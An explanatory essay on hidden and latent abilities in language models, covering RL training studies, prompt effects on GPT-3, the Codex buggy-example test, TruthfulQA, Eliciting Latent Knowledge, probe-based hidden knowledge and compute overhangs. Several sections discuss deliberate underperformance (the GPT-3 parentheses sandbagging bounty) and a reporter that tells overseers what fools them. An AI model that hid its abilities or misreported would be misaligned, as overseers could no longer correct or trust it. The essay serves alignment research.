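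Training could plausibly also make a practically unreachable solution common without teaching any new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies the arithmetic behind the mirage argument, in which one wrong step ruins a long solution. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the accuracy per step to 90%, the model solves the 20-step problem 12% of the time. No realistic number of attempts would have found that solution before training, even though the model could already do every step. Whether this counts as a new ability depends entirely on the limit in the definition.

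Experiments with artificial tasks can avoid the problem of proving that a model lacks an ability, because the researchers decide what it learns beforehand. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model first learned to solve separate mathematical sub-problems. Reinforcement learning could then teach it to chain three to five of them, but only if it had already seen some examples that chained two. Without those examples, it did not improve at all, even though it had every component skill. *Select and Improve* notes that this conflicts with a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) supports the finding of Yuan and colleagues, provided that the model has first learned the component skills thoroughly.

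Part of the conflict may come from how often the model succeeds by accident, since reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that a model learned a new action once that action had succeeded in enough groups of attempts, and that the researchers could calculate the number of groups before training. Rewards for partial progress can help a model that would otherwise succeed too rarely to learn. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a base model produced the desired behaviour about 0.5% of the time. Training that rewarded only complete success failed, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. Given 256 attempts, though, the base model would already have had a 72% chance of succeeding at least once.

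Help from a teacher also widens what a model can do. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its own base model at every number of attempts they plotted. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gave guidance on problems near or beyond the limit of what the base model could solve, and reinforcement learning then consolidated the new methods. Both single-attempt scores and pass@256 rose. In both studies, some of the new ability came from the teacher.

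*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes solves the whole problem, training mostly makes success more frequent. If it has only the component skills, training can sometimes combine them. If it lacks those too, rewarding correct answers is unlikely to teach them. This account fits most of the results, including the comparisons over many attempts that seemed to show training adds nothing.

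*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of problems a model can solve early in training, but can widen it if training continues long enough. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also attributes modest real improvements to longer runs. The largest model Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and several of the later studies used models with fewer than 2 billion. Leading developers train far larger models for much longer, so their systems may have gained more new abilities than these experiments suggest.

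## Why a model might not use what it knows

An unclear prompt can hide an ability because the model continues the wrong task. Even a prompt that makes the task clear can make a wrong answer the most likely continuation. In 2020, several people who wrote about AI safety concluded from this that GPT-3 was not trying to answer well. OpenAI had trained it to predict text, and when a prompt reads as if a confused person wrote it, the best prediction is that the confusion will continue.

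### The likely author of a prompt

A base model learns to continue each document as its author did. Some authors are experts and others are careless, so predicting well includes working out from the text so far what kind of author is writing. The sum that Xie and colleagues used for tasks also works for authors:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | author, question) · P(author | prompt)

Suppose a model answers correctly 95% of the time when it continues an expert's text and 30% of the time when it continues a careless person's. If the prompt makes it 90% likely that the author is an expert, the model will be right 88.5% of the time. If a sloppy prompt lowers that likelihood to 20%, the model will be right 43% of the time, although its weights contain the same knowledge.

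Early users saw small signs that GPT-3 didn't always use what it knew. It tended to continue misspelled prompts with more misspellings. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker asked it how many eyes the sun has, and it answered with a number. He had used OpenAI's suggested prompt for questions and answers, in which every sample question had a short factual answer. In a document like that, another confident answer is more likely than an objection to the question.

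Random sampling adds to the problem. In the comments on nostalgebraist's 2021 essay, Janus noted that GPT-3 can't take back a wrong word and has to continue the text with it, so one unlucky pick can turn an expert's document into one by someone who makes mistakes.

### Whether GPT-3 could reason

The sceptics' best-known tests came from Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who argued in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2020 that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. They gave it about 80 commonsense problems, nearly all at two settings. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers across the 157 tests. That is a poor record for a system that people might rely on, but with about one continuation per problem and setting, the tests could not distinguish problems GPT-3 was unable to solve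 from problems it could solve but had continued badly.

A LessWrong user gave GPT-3 some questions that Marcus had earlier used against GPT-2. The prompt introduced Stephen Hawking as a very smart man who answers clearly and correctly. When the user asked how many cookies there are on three plates with one cookie each, "Hawking" said eight. GPT-3 then also wrote the user's reply, which corrected the answer to three. The user concluded that GPT-3 often knows more than its answers show.

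This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each answer is partly a random draw and the number three was already in the question. A related example in the same discussion shows how much luck could matter. One person got a correct answer about four plates with two cookies each by writing the problem as a textbook exercise. Another person tried this about 20 times before GPT-3 gave the right number, with the explanation "There are 4 cookies, so the answer is 8."

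### Balanced parentheses

A string of parentheses is balanced if each opening one has a matching closing one, so "(())" is balanced and "(()" is not. In July 2020, Arthur Breitman tried to teach this to a character named John in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, but John kept getting it wrong.

After GPT-3 wrote text in which a character named John failed to recognise balanced parentheses, Eliezer Yudkowsky said on Twitter that this could be the first case of an AI pretending to be stupider than it is. GPT-3 might have been unable to recognise them, or it might have needed a different prompt. But it might also have detected the pattern in that run and made John fail because he was the sort of character who would. Yudkowsky found it scariest that nobody could tell which of these had happened.

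He offered OpenAI $1,000 for any way to tell definitively whether GPT-3 had been "deliberately" sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) in that run. He would not pay for showing that GPT-3 failed at the task under many other prompts, though he agreed that this would answer the question in a less interesting way. He expected no one to claim the bounty. He also urged OpenAI to record inputs and random seeds, so it could reproduce any run exactly, and to develop better ways to see what happens inside its models.

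Breitman himself rejected the word "pretend". He expected GPT-3 to define a monotreme correctly if someone asked it directly, and to predict ignorance if the speaker in a story was someone's young nephew. Others said more bluntly that GPT-3's training rewards only imitating text, so it naturally writes something stupid when the text calls for it. One commenter suggested a useful criterion, which was that deliberately playing dumb would mean choosing a *less* likely continuation to serve some other goal, and nothing in John's failure suggested that GPT-3 had done this.

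This reply removes intent from the explanation but leaves open how the network arrives at a wrong answer. It may work out the right answer and then change it to suit the character, or it may never work out the right answer. A commenter gave an example from another AI Dungeon story, in which a character is asked for 8 + 2 + 8 + 1 + 1 and guesses 19. Her face falls when she reads the correct answer, 20, on a screen. GPT-3 wrote both numbers, but we can't tell from the text alone whether it had computed 20 before it wrote 19.

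GPT-3 probably could not do the parentheses task. One LessWrong user tried offering characters money, consulting mathematicians, and switching to a calculator and a simulated Python program. The calculator reported that the parentheses in "(A-B)^2" were unbalanced. When the user set up a mathematician who wrote out examples, the model eventually got stuck writing opening parentheses. John's mistakes may have happened because GPT-3 was writing an ignorant character, but that doesn't explain the calculator's mistake, since a calculator in a story would normally be right. These trials were informal, and AI Dungeon probably used settings that favoured creative writing over accuracy, so by Gwern's rule about sampling they are strong evidence but not proof.

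Another user proposed giving the model problems of increasing difficulty and comparing the probability of a correct answer when it writes a clever character's lines with the probability when it writes a dull character's. This would measure how much the character affects the answer, but it would not show whether the network computes the correct answer when it writes the dull character's lines.

### Three explanations for a wrong answer

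People in the parentheses dispute conflated several explanations that require different evidence. Each explanation applies only if the model has some relevant knowledge, which GPT-3 may not have had in this case.

| Explanation | What happens in the model | What should change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge encoded but not expressed | Its internal state distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but this has too little effect on the output | A method that reads the internal state, or sometimes a different form of question |
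| Imitation of a weaker author | It produces the answer that the apparent author would give | A prompt that implies a better author |
| Deliberate underperformance | It could give the better answer but withholds it to further some goal | A change in what it would gain by failing |

Imitation and unexpressed knowledge can occur together, because a model might compute the right answer while writing a character's mistake. Deliberate underperformance also requires a goal that failing would serve. A story about a dim character can explain why John fails without giving GPT-3 a reason to hide its abilities from Breitman.

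It also matters whether there is a single agent behind all the characters. According to Janus, Gwern thought of GPT-3 as an agent that wants to play roles accurately. Janus disagreed, because some characters lacked skills that would clearly have made them better imitations. In Janus's sorting test, for example, GPT-3 did much worse with the plain English request than with the Python prompt, though nothing in the request suggested an author who would get the order wrong. An actor with access to all of GPT-3's skills would have sorted the list both times. nostalgebraist similarly saw no stable store of skills in GPT-3, which seemed to succeed or fail at imitating each of thousands of kinds of people almost independently. These observations are good evidence against a hidden agent in GPT-3, though Janus expected larger models to become more unified.

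A few weeks before the bounty, Abram Demski (2020) tried to separate some of these cases using puns in *How "honest" is GPT-3?*. In a conversation with Gwern, GPT-3 had offered nonsensical puns about cats and then nonsensical explanations of them. Demski described three scenarios. GPT-3 might have no common understanding behind the puns and the explanations. It might have a poor understanding of puns and use it as well as it could for both. Or it might understand puns well and deliberately explain them badly, as people often do. Demski guessed that the first was true.

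Demski proposed training GPT-3 further on puns alone and checking whether its explanations of them also improved. If they did, puns and explanations would probably draw on the same knowledge. But a deceptive model would also use that knowledge for both, so the experiment could not show that the model was honest. Gwern ran a simpler test, giving GPT-3 a few good examples and then asking it to explain other people's puns. It failed abysmally. Gwern blamed the tokeniser, since a model that does not receive words as letters has trouble detecting that they sound alike.

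Imitation of a weaker author is not always the right explanation for a model's poor output, even where it sounds natural. Someone else suggested that GPT-3 wrote nonsense in these conversations because most chatbot transcripts on the web come from worse chatbots. Gwern had wondered about this too, but had noticed no difference in quality between prompts that mentioned an AI and those that didn't. Real transcripts may be rare online, and the AIs in fictional dialogues usually talk as well as the people do.

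### Prompts as an alignment problem

Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people want. Later in July 2020, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that few-shot prompting was already an alignment problem, because GPT-3 could add but people had to show it examples before it did. He distinguished capability, which is how well the model predicts human writing, from alignment, which is finding a prompt that, in human writing, would be followed by what the user wants. He thought capability was still the main limit on GPT-3's usefulness. But enlarging the model was an obvious way to improve capability, and there was no comparable way to improve alignment.

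Wentworth's hardest case was a prompt for a workable design for a cheap fusion generator. People who claim to have such a design are usually cranks, so a model that predicts text better would imitate a crank more convincingly. Scale alone does not fix this, because it makes the model better at predicting what people would write, which in this case is usually not a workable design.

A critic in the comments replied that this was ordinary supervised learning under a grander name, and that OpenAI could probably solve the problem within months by letting users submit pairs of inputs and outputs and collecting feedback. This was a good forecast for everyday tasks, since instruction tuning has removed most of the need to coax a model into attempting a translation or a sum. Instruction tuning helps less with the fusion generator, because nobody can write the example answers. Wentworth's broad use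 of "alignment" has still lasted. A 2022 lecture at Princeton gives the researcher Sam Bowman's informal definition of alignment as adapting systems that have useful skills so that they reliably use those skills to do what we want.

### Codex and the buggy examples

OpenAI turned the idea into an experiment in 2021 with Codex, a series of GPT models fine-tuned on public code from GitHub. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) call a model misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell which of the two the user wants. A model counts as capable of a task if people can get it to do the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, or by any other technique that draws on a latent ability without adding a new one.

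The researchers wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 programming problems from HumanEval, then tested Codex on 158 problems from the same benchmark. Before each problem, the prompt contained three examples with correct code, three with subtly buggy code, or no examples. The bugs were common ones, such as counting one step too many, and the buggy code often ran without an error message.

Codex wrote worse programs after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones. Since it could write better code when given correct examples, Chen and colleagues concluded that it was misaligned and that more scale would probably make the problem worse.

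Under the likely-author formula, the gap might grow as models get larger. Suppose a small model writes correct code 10% of the time when it imitates a careful programmer and 8% when it imitates a careless one. If buggy examples make it 20 percentage points more likely to imitate the careless programmer, its score falls by 0.4 points. A larger model might score 40% and 15%, and might also be better at spotting the bugs, so that the same examples make it 60 points more likely to imitate the careless programmer. Its score would then fall by 15 points.

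As with GPT-3's few-shot gap, the difference in percentage points can also widen because larger models start from a higher score. If buggy examples make every model lose a fifth of its correct programs, a model that solves 5% of the problems loses one point and a model that solves 25% loses five. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which classes the Codex result as unwanted imitation, notes that larger models still wrote correct code more often than smaller ones, even after buggy examples. A user with a bad prompt was therefore still better off with a larger model, though further from the best that model could do.

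Chen and colleagues considered another explanation, that the buggy prompts were so unusual that they left the model unable to write good code. They thought this unlikely to matter much because GitHub contains plenty of bad code. The definition also requires the model to be able to tell when the user wants correct code. They did not test this, but assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach the model to recognise the instruction.

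Imitation explains the Codex result better than a failure to react to bugs, which was the apparent cause of poor results in a later experiment. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports tests in which the half-written program that the model had to finish contained the potential bug. The success rate on HumanEval problems fell from between 41% and 55% to between 0.5% and 3.1%, and the models often wrote the same completion as they would have without the bug. But ignoring a bug is harmful only when the new code has to work around it. In the Codex test, the bugs were in other, finished programs, so a model that ignored them would have scored the same as after correct examples. Codex scored lower, so it must have responded to the bugs somehow.

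Rohin Shah liked the experiment because it resembled the failure he expected from dangerous AI systems, which would know how to do what people want but not be motivated to do it. Another researcher objected that "motivated" was misleading, because Codex continues text and so should be expected to follow buggy code with more buggy code. Shah replied that he cared whether the system solved his problem, whatever its training objective had been. The objector eventually accepted the word "misaligned" but pointed out that if a model has no motivation of its own, people can change what it does just by changing the prompt. A model that underperformed to protect a goal would be much harder to correct.

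### Common falsehoods

TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, tests for false answers that a model is likely to give *because* it has learned what people write. Its 817 questions cover subjects on which some people hold false beliefs, including health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences follow, for example, GPT-3 gave the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories. By contrast, when GPT-3 gives 14,812 as the answer to 1,241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643), it has probably failed to learn multiplication well enough, and better training on the same kind of text should correct that.

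The best model was the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers. It answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family. But the larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions made by changing a few words of the originals, so the odd phrasing of the questions does not explain why they were less truthful on the originals.

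The comparison has two weaknesses. Lin and colleagues wrote more than half of the questions by trying drafts on the largest GPT-3 and discarding most of those it got right, which biased the test against that model in particular. But this filtering can't have caused the same trend in other model families. Lin and colleagues also counted "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model could score well without knowing anything. A small model that gives vague or irrelevant answers also avoids many falsehoods.

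TruthfulQA measures whether models repeat common falsehoods, so a low score also doesn't show how often these models had learned the truth as well. The improvement from a better prompt suggests that they had for some questions, but for others they may have learned only the falsehood.

### Health advice and a missing diamond

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed that researchers work on this problem with the models they already had. Her main example was medicine. GPT-3 was trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that it might be able to give better advice than strangers on Reddit. Instead it seemed to "want" to play "a strange improv game", in which it posed as a random internet user. Cotra asked how people who know less medicine than the model could get its best advice and recognize it when they did.

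A commenter questioned whether GPT-3 had superior medical advice to elicit. It might have a good model of medicine and a separate model of the mistakes people make, in which case the right training could remove the mistakes. Or it might have only a jumble of things people say about illness, with nothing to distinguish the true ones, and someone would have to supply the truth from outside. The commenter guessed that GPT-3 was somewhere in between.

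Cotra's "sandwiching" experiments offer a way to test whether a model has an ability it isn't using. Researchers choose a task on which the model's skill falls between that of two groups of people, such as programmers and people who can't code. They first fine-tune the model with the experts' help to see how good it can get. Then they try to reach the same level using only the non-experts, who might get help from other models or split the problem into smaller parts. The level reached with the experts' help serves as a target, which wouldn't exist for a model that was better than everyone. Some of the ability may come from the experts' training, though, so reaching the target doesn't prove that the original model had it.

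Sandwiching relies on someone who can check the answers. In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which addresses cases where nobody can. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look normal, even though the AI's internal state might contain the fact that the diamond was gone. The problem is to train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions truthfully from that internal state.

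The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases where people know the answer. Two very different reporters would answer all of these correctly. One translates what the AI's internal state represents about the diamond. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. They disagree only when the video fools people, and the training data can't include those cases with correct labels because people would label them wrongly. Demski had drawn on an earlier version of this worry, from Christiano's 2020 essay *Inaccessible Information*, when asking whether GPT-3 was honest.

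Few-shot prompts have the same limitation. Examples written by people show the model which answers people accept as correct. They work well for translation and arithmetic, where people can check the answer, but they can't show the model that it should give the true answer where people are mistaken. However, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes a model that has knowledge people lack, and GPT-3's results were never strong evidence that it had much of this knowledge.

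### Measuring knowledge inside the model

All of these arguments need some way to find out what a model knows other than by asking it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried to provide one for simple facts. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers. For each question, they take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and compute

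K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

The score can be external, computed from the probabilities the model gives to its output, or internal, computed from the numbers inside the network. If an internal score ranks the answers better than every external one, the model has hidden knowledge.

They tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to classify each as correct or incorrect, and added the true answer if it had not appeared. They used three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability corrected for length, and the probability that the model would output "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. For the internal score, they used a probe,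 a simple linear classifier trained on other questions to predict whether an answer is right from the network's internal state.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. These are some of the scores for Gemma 2, the model from Google:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
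| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would answer "BMW" about three times in four, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Yet the probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

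The probe did better than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of fact. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked every pair correctly although the model never generated a correct answer and gave the true one a probability below 1%. That is roughly one in eight of the questions on which the models failed in all 1,000 attempts, which made up 56% of the total. With 100 different wrong answers, chance would put the true answer first only about 1% of the time.

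This finding is the clearest evidence that a model can encode knowledge it does not express. The models had been trained to answer questions and were asked directly, so they had no ignorant character to imitate. The finding also goes beyond the latent capabilities that prompting and repeated sampling can uncover, because the models almost never produce some of these answers.

Gekhman and colleagues' term for this, "perfect knowledge", is generous. In the Volvo example, the probe gave the best answer a probability of only 0.465 and the other correct answer 0.080, so a 50% cut-off applied to each answer separately would have rejected all six. The probe's scores contained information about which answers were better, but people usually mean more than that by knowing a fact.

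The size of the gap also depends on the external scores. Knowledge counts as hidden only if no external score does as well as the internal one, and the study could try only three external scores. Asking the model whether an answer was true worked better than the other two in every case and accounted for the small gap in Llama. The study used one wording for each question to save computation, and better questions might narrow the gap further.

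The practical gain was small. Taking the most likely word at each step gave 21.2% correct answers, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples gave 23.7%. When the researchers added the true answer to the samples, the figure rose to 32.0%. Much of the hidden knowledge therefore helps only if someone else supplies the right answer.

A probe could have helped with Yudkowsky's bounty. Using GPT-3's weights and the text of the game, OpenAI could have trained a probe to detect balanced parentheses in ordinary text, then applied it at the point where John answers. A correct reading there would have made simple inability a less likely explanation for John's failure. To distinguish imitation from deliberate underperformance, the researchers would then have had to keep John equally dim while changing what GPT-3 could gain from his failure. It is hard to say what a model trained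 only to predict text could gain.

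## Overhangs of hardware and overhangs of capability

AI safety writers use the term "overhang" for two kinds of unused resource. A compute overhang exists when the hardware and money already available would allow much stronger systems than anyone has trained. In the summer of 2020, people who had read the GPT-3 paper pointed to the money and chips that nobody had yet spent on a larger model. A capability overhang is the gap between what an existing model can do and what its users get from it, as when a trained model has knowledge it rarely expresses.

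Compute overhangs and capability overhangs need different evidence. A compute overhang requires that models keep improving as compute grows and that someone can afford much more of it. GPT-3's smooth loss curve bears on the first condition, and company accounts bear on the second. Prompts are irrelevant to both. Evidence for a capability overhang has to come from an unchanged model, as when a better prompt raises its score by 40 points. Either overhang could exist without the other. A model might have large hidden abilities even if nobody could afford to train a bigger one, and a rich company might be able to train one a thousand times larger even if users already got the current model's best work.

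### Hardware that waits for software

The older idea concerned only hardware. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote about a "computing overhang" in 2012, and Muehlhauser explained it again with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Why we need friendly AI* (2014). If computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove extremely hard to find, a huge amount of cheap hardware will already exist when someone finds them. People could copy the new AI across all of it, and AIs would soon outnumber humans. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, so powerful AI is rare at first.

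Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used the idea in an argument about how fast AI would improve once it reached human level. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, gives his model as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Unused hardware lowers recalcitrance, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. Unread text lowers it too, because an AI that reads quickly could take in the whole internet.

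One participant in the reading group doubted that these reserves would still be there when an AI reached human level. An AI that could read very fast would probably have read most of the internet by then, and its developers would probably already be using a lot of hardware if hardware was cheap and helped.

GPT-3 supported the point about text. OpenAI had already trained it on roughly 200 billion words, yet it was still far below human level at most things. GPT-3 fit the point about hardware less well, because it had cost very little by the standards of the largest technology companies.

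### Jones's argument

In July 2020, orthonormal mentioned a reduced chance of a hardware overhang in a post on developmental stages. Andy Jones (2020) replied in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that there might already be one. He defined an overhang as a period in which people could build transformative AI but don't, because nobody has realised it is possible. Unlike Bostrom's version, in which the software is missing, Jones's assumes that the hardware and the method both exist and that people have only to decide to use them.

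His argument ran as follows:

1. GPT-3 was cheap. Jones put the compute at $5 million and guessed that labour had cost another $10 million.
2. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development, and about the same again on capital investment. Jones rounded the total to $100 billion a year, so a $1 billion project would take 1% of it.
3. GPT-3 had obvious commercial value, which gave executives a reason to spend the money. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from the market.
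4. With $1 billion, a company could train a model with at least 100 times GPT-3's compute.

Jones concluded that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months".

The fourth step depends on the price of computing. OpenAI reported that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Jones calculated two prices per petaflop/s-day by spreading the cost of a chip over one year of use. The last two columns apply his prices to GPT-3 and to a model with 100 times its compute.

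| Chip | Price | Trillion operations per second | Cost per petaflop/s-day | GPT-3 | 100 times GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | $10,000 | 30 | about $1,000 | $3.6 million | $364 million |
| Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti | $1,000 | 125 | about $25 | $91,000 | $9.1 million |

The published estimate of GPT-3's cost was based on the V100, a data-centre chip, whereas the RTX 2080 Ti was a gaming card. Jones doubted that anyone could reach the lower price in practice, since otherwise someone would have built GPT-3 much sooner. But even at the higher price, a hundredfold increase would have cost well under $1 billion.

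Jones then looked for obstacles other than money. His reading of the scaling laws was that the trend would break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times what GPT-3 had used. He had no good answer to this. He suggested that the trend might continue further with models that could process longer passages, but thought it more likely that he had misunderstood something.

He was less worried about data. Under the scaling laws of the time, the text a model needs grows with the square root of compute, so a thousandfold increase in compute would require about 32 times GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, or 10 trillion. The world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that. Under the ratio from DeepMind's later Chinchilla work, the same compute would require roughly 33 trillion tokens.

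The supply of chips was a more serious problem for the forecast. Jones estimated that GPT-3's hardware came to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a single project 100 times larger would need a whole quarter's sales. He recognised that several such projects could exhaust the supply, and that manufacturers could hardly expand production within months. He also thought that engineers might need more than months to learn how to connect hundreds of thousands of chips. These constraints cast more doubt on the timing than on the claim that companies could afford much larger models.

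Another reason Gwern thought GPT-3 was nowhere near the limits of existing hardware was that it had used only about twice the compute that OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Gwern thought that models with trillions of parameters would cost between $10 million and $100 million, and that the main thing missing was an organisation willing to try.

### What the companies did

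The larger projects did not arrive within months. In January 2021, Google described a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, but the model used only a small part of its network for each token, so it needed far less than 100 times GPT-3's compute. Nine months after the post, a reader asked in the comments whether Jones had changed his mind. Jones called the post "shrill" and said he regretted not making more concrete predictions.

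Jones thought he had gone wrong by assuming that other people would react to GPT-3 as strongly as he had. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety, even among people he would have expected to do so. He still believed there was an overhang of several orders of magnitude, but persuading the people who controlled budgets was much harder than he had thought. He now saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months, but thought one a hundred times larger was very unlikely in that time.

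Gwern attributed the delay to budgets. GPT-3 had used up the overhang in what a company would normally let a small computer science research project spend. Going much further would require a far larger budget, though still a small one by the standards of other industries. Gwern compared it to a tenth of the cost of a failed erectile dysfunction drug. Few executives believed in scaling enough to approve that much for a language model.

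This explains the delay better than a shortage of money does, though the explanation was made after the event. Hardly any compute overhang was left after GPT-3 if a company's willingness to spend counts as a constraint, but the overhang was still enormous if only its ability to spend counts. Jones had measured how much companies could spend and forecast how much they would be willing to spend.

Google's PaLM, with about eight times GPT-3's compute, came out in April 2022, so Jones's revised forecast was only slightly too high. The first model to use more than 100 times GPT-3's compute is harder to date, because OpenAI did not disclose the training compute of GPT-4 in 2023, and Google did not disclose Gemini's. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, certainly used more than that. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token,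 that is about 440,000 petaflop/s-days, or 120 times GPT-3's compute.

Judging by those two models, the largest disclosed training runs grew about threefold a year between 2020 and 2024, so a hundredfold increase took about four years. Llama 3.1 was trained with more than 40 times the compute at which Jones had expected the scaling trend to break down.

By 2026, companies were willing to spend far more. In October, The Next Web reported Bloomberg's count that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion (*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. But even if the payments were spread equally over 30 years, they would come to $100 billion a year, Jones's figure for everything Google, Amazon and Microsoft spent on research and investment in 2020.

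Jones had also speculated about what would follow a thousandfold increase, when a model would cost $1 billion. Another thousandfold increase would bring that to $1 trillion, more than he thought existing markets could raise. The commitments are three times as large, but they pay for many models and for the data centres that serve users, so they don't show that anyone would spend $1 trillion on one training run. They also don't show how large the overhang was in 2020, since much of this money depends on revenue and investor interest that came later.

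### Copies of a trained model

Training larger models reduces the overhang that Jones described, but not the one that Muehlhauser and Bostrom had in mind, which concerns how many copies of an AI the existing hardware could run. In comments on Jones's post, Gwern pointed out that training a neural network takes far more compute than running it, so whoever has the hardware to train a powerful network can immediately run many copies of it.

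Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on one takes. The compute that trains a model on D tokens could therefore generate 3D tokens, whatever the size of the model. If the training lasts T seconds and each copy writes s tokens per second, the same hardware can run

copies = 3D / (T · s)

For GPT-3, D was 300 billion. If the training had taken a year and each copy wrote ten tokens per second, which is faster than people talk, the hardware could run about 2,900 copies. On the same assumptions, the figure for Llama 3.1 is about 150,000. These are upper estimates, since chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) expects millions of copies if a system similar to today's language models reaches human-level general intelligence.

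The growth in training between 2020 and 2024 probably made this overhang larger. Reasoning models have the opposite effect, because they write thousands of tokens before answering, so each copy finishes fewer tasks in a day.

Using one term for both ideas has caused confusion. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a LessWrong post from March 2023, prompted a proposal to talk separately about overhangs before and after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Before AGI, an overhang exists to the extent that someone could find the right algorithm while training runs were still far smaller than they could soon become, which is close to what worried Jones.

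### Unknown abilities and unused ones

Jack Clark, who co-authored the GPT-3 paper and later co-founded Anthropic, did much to popularise the phrase "capability overhang". In *Import AI 310*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2022) remarked that the overhang kept getting more significant "everywhere you look". The remark introduced a list of 137 abilities that had emerged in larger language models. Clark thought that existing models were far more capable than people realised and that the techniques for exploring them were immature. He was particularly concerned about abilities that nobody knew of because nobody had thought to test for them.

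A list of emergent abilities is only indirect evidence of a capability overhang. It compares models, showing that large ones can do things that small ones can't, whereas a capability overhang concerns a single model. But if nobody can predict which abilities a larger model will have, its developers probably won't test for all of them. An overhang is therefore likely in any new large model, though this doesn't show how big it is.

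Two days after that issue, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its model was a descendant of GPT-3. Outside developers had been able to use GPT-3 since 2020, but most people had never tried it. Part of ChatGPT's effect came from making existing abilities easy to access, but OpenAI had also trained the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so ChatGPT is not a pure example of a capability overhang.

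In March 2023, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted Clark as saying that GPT-4, like GPT-3, had a capability overhang. Clark's view was that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything GPT-4 could do when they released it, so they could not know all the ways people might misuse it.

By 2026 the phrase had a more commercial use. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the capability overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the idea kept coming up at Davos that January. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, used the phrase in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) for a gap between those who take advantage of AI tools and everybody else. Clark had worried about abilities that developers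 did not know about, while OpenAI was now talking mostly about abilities that it knew well but customers were not using.

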